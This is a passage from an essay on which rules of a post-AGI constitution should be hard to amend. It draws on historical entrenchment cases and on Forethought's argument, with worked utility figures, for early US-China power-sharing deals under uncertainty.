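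The same doctrine also let senior judges protect their own power to choose judges. In 2015 the court used it to strike down an amendment, passed by Parliament almost without opposition, that would have given politicians and other outsiders a part in the choice. A court that decides which provisions nobody may change holds a veto that voters have no legal way to remove, and the "basic structure" is vague enough to give judges wide discretion.

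Written clauses have the opposite weakness, because a court controlled by a powerful leader can strike them down. Honduras's constitution limited presidents to one term and forbade anyone to amend that limit. In 2012 its congress, then led by Juan Orlando Hernández, dismissed four of the five judges on the Supreme Court's constitutional panel. In 2015, with Hernández as president, the court ruled the limit invalid. This let him run again without an amendment, and he won a second term in 2017.

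The United States came close to entrenching slavery. In March 1861 Congress approved an amendment that would have forbidden any later amendment allowing Congress to abolish slavery in the states, but the Civil War began before enough states had ratified it. The original constitution contained a milder version, which protected the slave trade from amendment until 1808. Congress banned the import of slaves from 1 January 1808, the first day it could. Twenty years was far too long for the people enslaved in that time, but the end date let their contemporaries correct the mistake without a war.

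Making a rule impossible to amend therefore adds fairly little protection beyond a very high threshold. It rules out honest correction, and a leader who controls the judges can get around it anyway. A better design for AI would require something like eight votes out of nine, twice, with an election in between. This would still slow down necessary corrections, so it should apply to very few rules.

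### Bargains that cannot wait

Waiting to learn more makes sense only if the choice will still be available later, and Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some choices won't be. House insurance works only while nobody knows whose house will burn. Similarly, the United States and China might agree to share power while neither knows which of them would otherwise win, but afterwards the winner would have no reason to offer a share.

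In Forethought's example, one side will get a decisive lead and end up with 10,000 units of resources, while the other keeps 1. Each side cares about the order of magnitude of what it gets, so its utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources: 4 if it wins and 0 if it loses. If a side's chance of winning is p, its gamble is worth 4p, which is as good as a guaranteed 10^(4p) units. At even odds that is only 100 units, so both sides should greatly prefer a guaranteed 5,000. The surplus is what remains of the 10,000 after giving each side just enough to make it indifferent:

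| Favourite's chance of winning | Surplus from a deal, as a share of the total |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 90% | 60% |
| 95% | 37% |
| 99% | 9% |

Delay shrinks the surplus on average, even when nobody can predict which side will pull ahead. Suppose the odds are even today and will be 90 to 10 next year, with either side equally likely to be the favourite. The surplus will fall from 98% to 60% whichever side is ahead. Both sides will accept an even split only while the favourite's chance is below about 92%.

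The result depends heavily on the assumption of logarithmic utility. Two governments that valued every extra unit equally would get 5,000.5 units each on average from the gamble, slightly more than from an even split, so they would have no reason to make a deal. A leader who would not settle for half the world is exactly the person a deal is supposed to restrain. The result is less sensitive to overconfidence. Each side could believe it had a 90% chance of winning, which can't be true of both, and still prefer the even split.

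Forethought acknowledges that enforcement is the larger problem, because a side that becomes sure of winning gains by defecting. It suggests that the two sides could grow in step and punish small violations, or build AI systems that enforce the deal, with the risks already described. They could also make the agreement temporary, covering only resources likely to be useful within about twenty years. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed a review after thirty years, which Forethought thinks may have made agreement possible. But whichever state is stronger at renegotiation will demand more, so both may race to be stronger.

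Forethought's other worry is that people will sign away the future before they understand what it is worth. In the 1990s the Russian government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state assets, and many sold them at once for very little to a small group who became extremely rich. It considers four guardrails:

- Only people who can show that they understand a deal may enter it.
- An impartial body, or an AI model that the parties name in advance, may void a deal that was clearly unwise given what people knew when they made it.
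- Nobody may commit more than a fixed fraction of their future resources, say 10%.
- A deal may settle who owns resources while the law still forbids harmful uses of them.

A power to void a deal suits individuals better than states, because a state can use it to escape its commitments. The stronger side will say that the deal was ill-conceived from the start, and it will have better AI models to argue its case. A cap is harder to abuse because nobody has to interpret it.

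The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, commenting on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), a forum post summarising the paper, asked whether the parties could agree on general principles of exchange instead of settling terms, and trust smarter and wiser people in the future to apply them fairly. He suspected that really wise deals would look quite different from anything in the paper. This is the procedural reply again, and it handles ignorance well. But the losing side needs something to point to when the winner's appointees interpret "fair" in the winner's favour.

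The two ideas can work together. Suppose the agreement guarantees each side 1,000 of the 10,000 units and leaves the other 8,000 to later negotiation, and that in the worst case the winner takes all 8,000. At even odds, each side's expected utility is (log 9,000 + log 1,000) ÷ 2, or about 3.48, compared with 2 for the gamble and 3.70 for an even split. The guarantee achieves 87% of the even split's gain over the gamble while fixing only a fifth of the resources. The side more likely to win would accept it until its chance of winning reached about 98%, which would leave more time to agree.

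Another commenter, Michael Dickens, objected that if the two countries could cooperate, they should agree not to build superintelligence until there was broad consensus on how to do it safely. A halt that both sides observed would also help with the closing window, because the odds would shift more slowly. OscarD thought two rival blocs might fight or threaten each other, and preferred a single AI system built jointly. Any mistake in that system's design would be very hard to correct, so it seems a poor choice for an early agreement.

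### Candidates for a small fixed core

A provision deserves the strongest protection if a breach would leave people unable to correct it, and if officials could recognise a breach without first settling a dispute about AI policy. Few provisions pass both tests, but these seem to:

- Nobody may use AI to cancel or rig a vote, disable a court or stay in office after losing it. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* recommends constraints on AI that assists coups, and several suppliers of military AI. The number of suppliers can change, but one person must not control all of them.
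- People keep their votes, their freedom to criticise the government and their access to information about how officials use the strongest systems.
- An AI system with power over the police or the army must accept suspension by people whom its principal does not control.
- A short list of irreversible acts needs the highest threshold and a waiting period.
- Each party to a power-sharing agreement keeps a minimum share, whoever comes out ahead.
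- The amendment rule protects all of these provisions and itself.

The minimum share is the most doubtful item. Forethought argues for early deals partly by claiming that both parties gain and nobody else is hurt, but if the United States and China divided the future between them, most of humanity would have no say, which is a more practical form of Schliesser's complaint about legislating without consent. Fixing only a fifth helps because the rest stays open, and the two governments could set aside part of the guaranteed fifth for everyone else. Countries outside the agreement would have to bargain for that before the odds changed, while both leaders still wanted their support.
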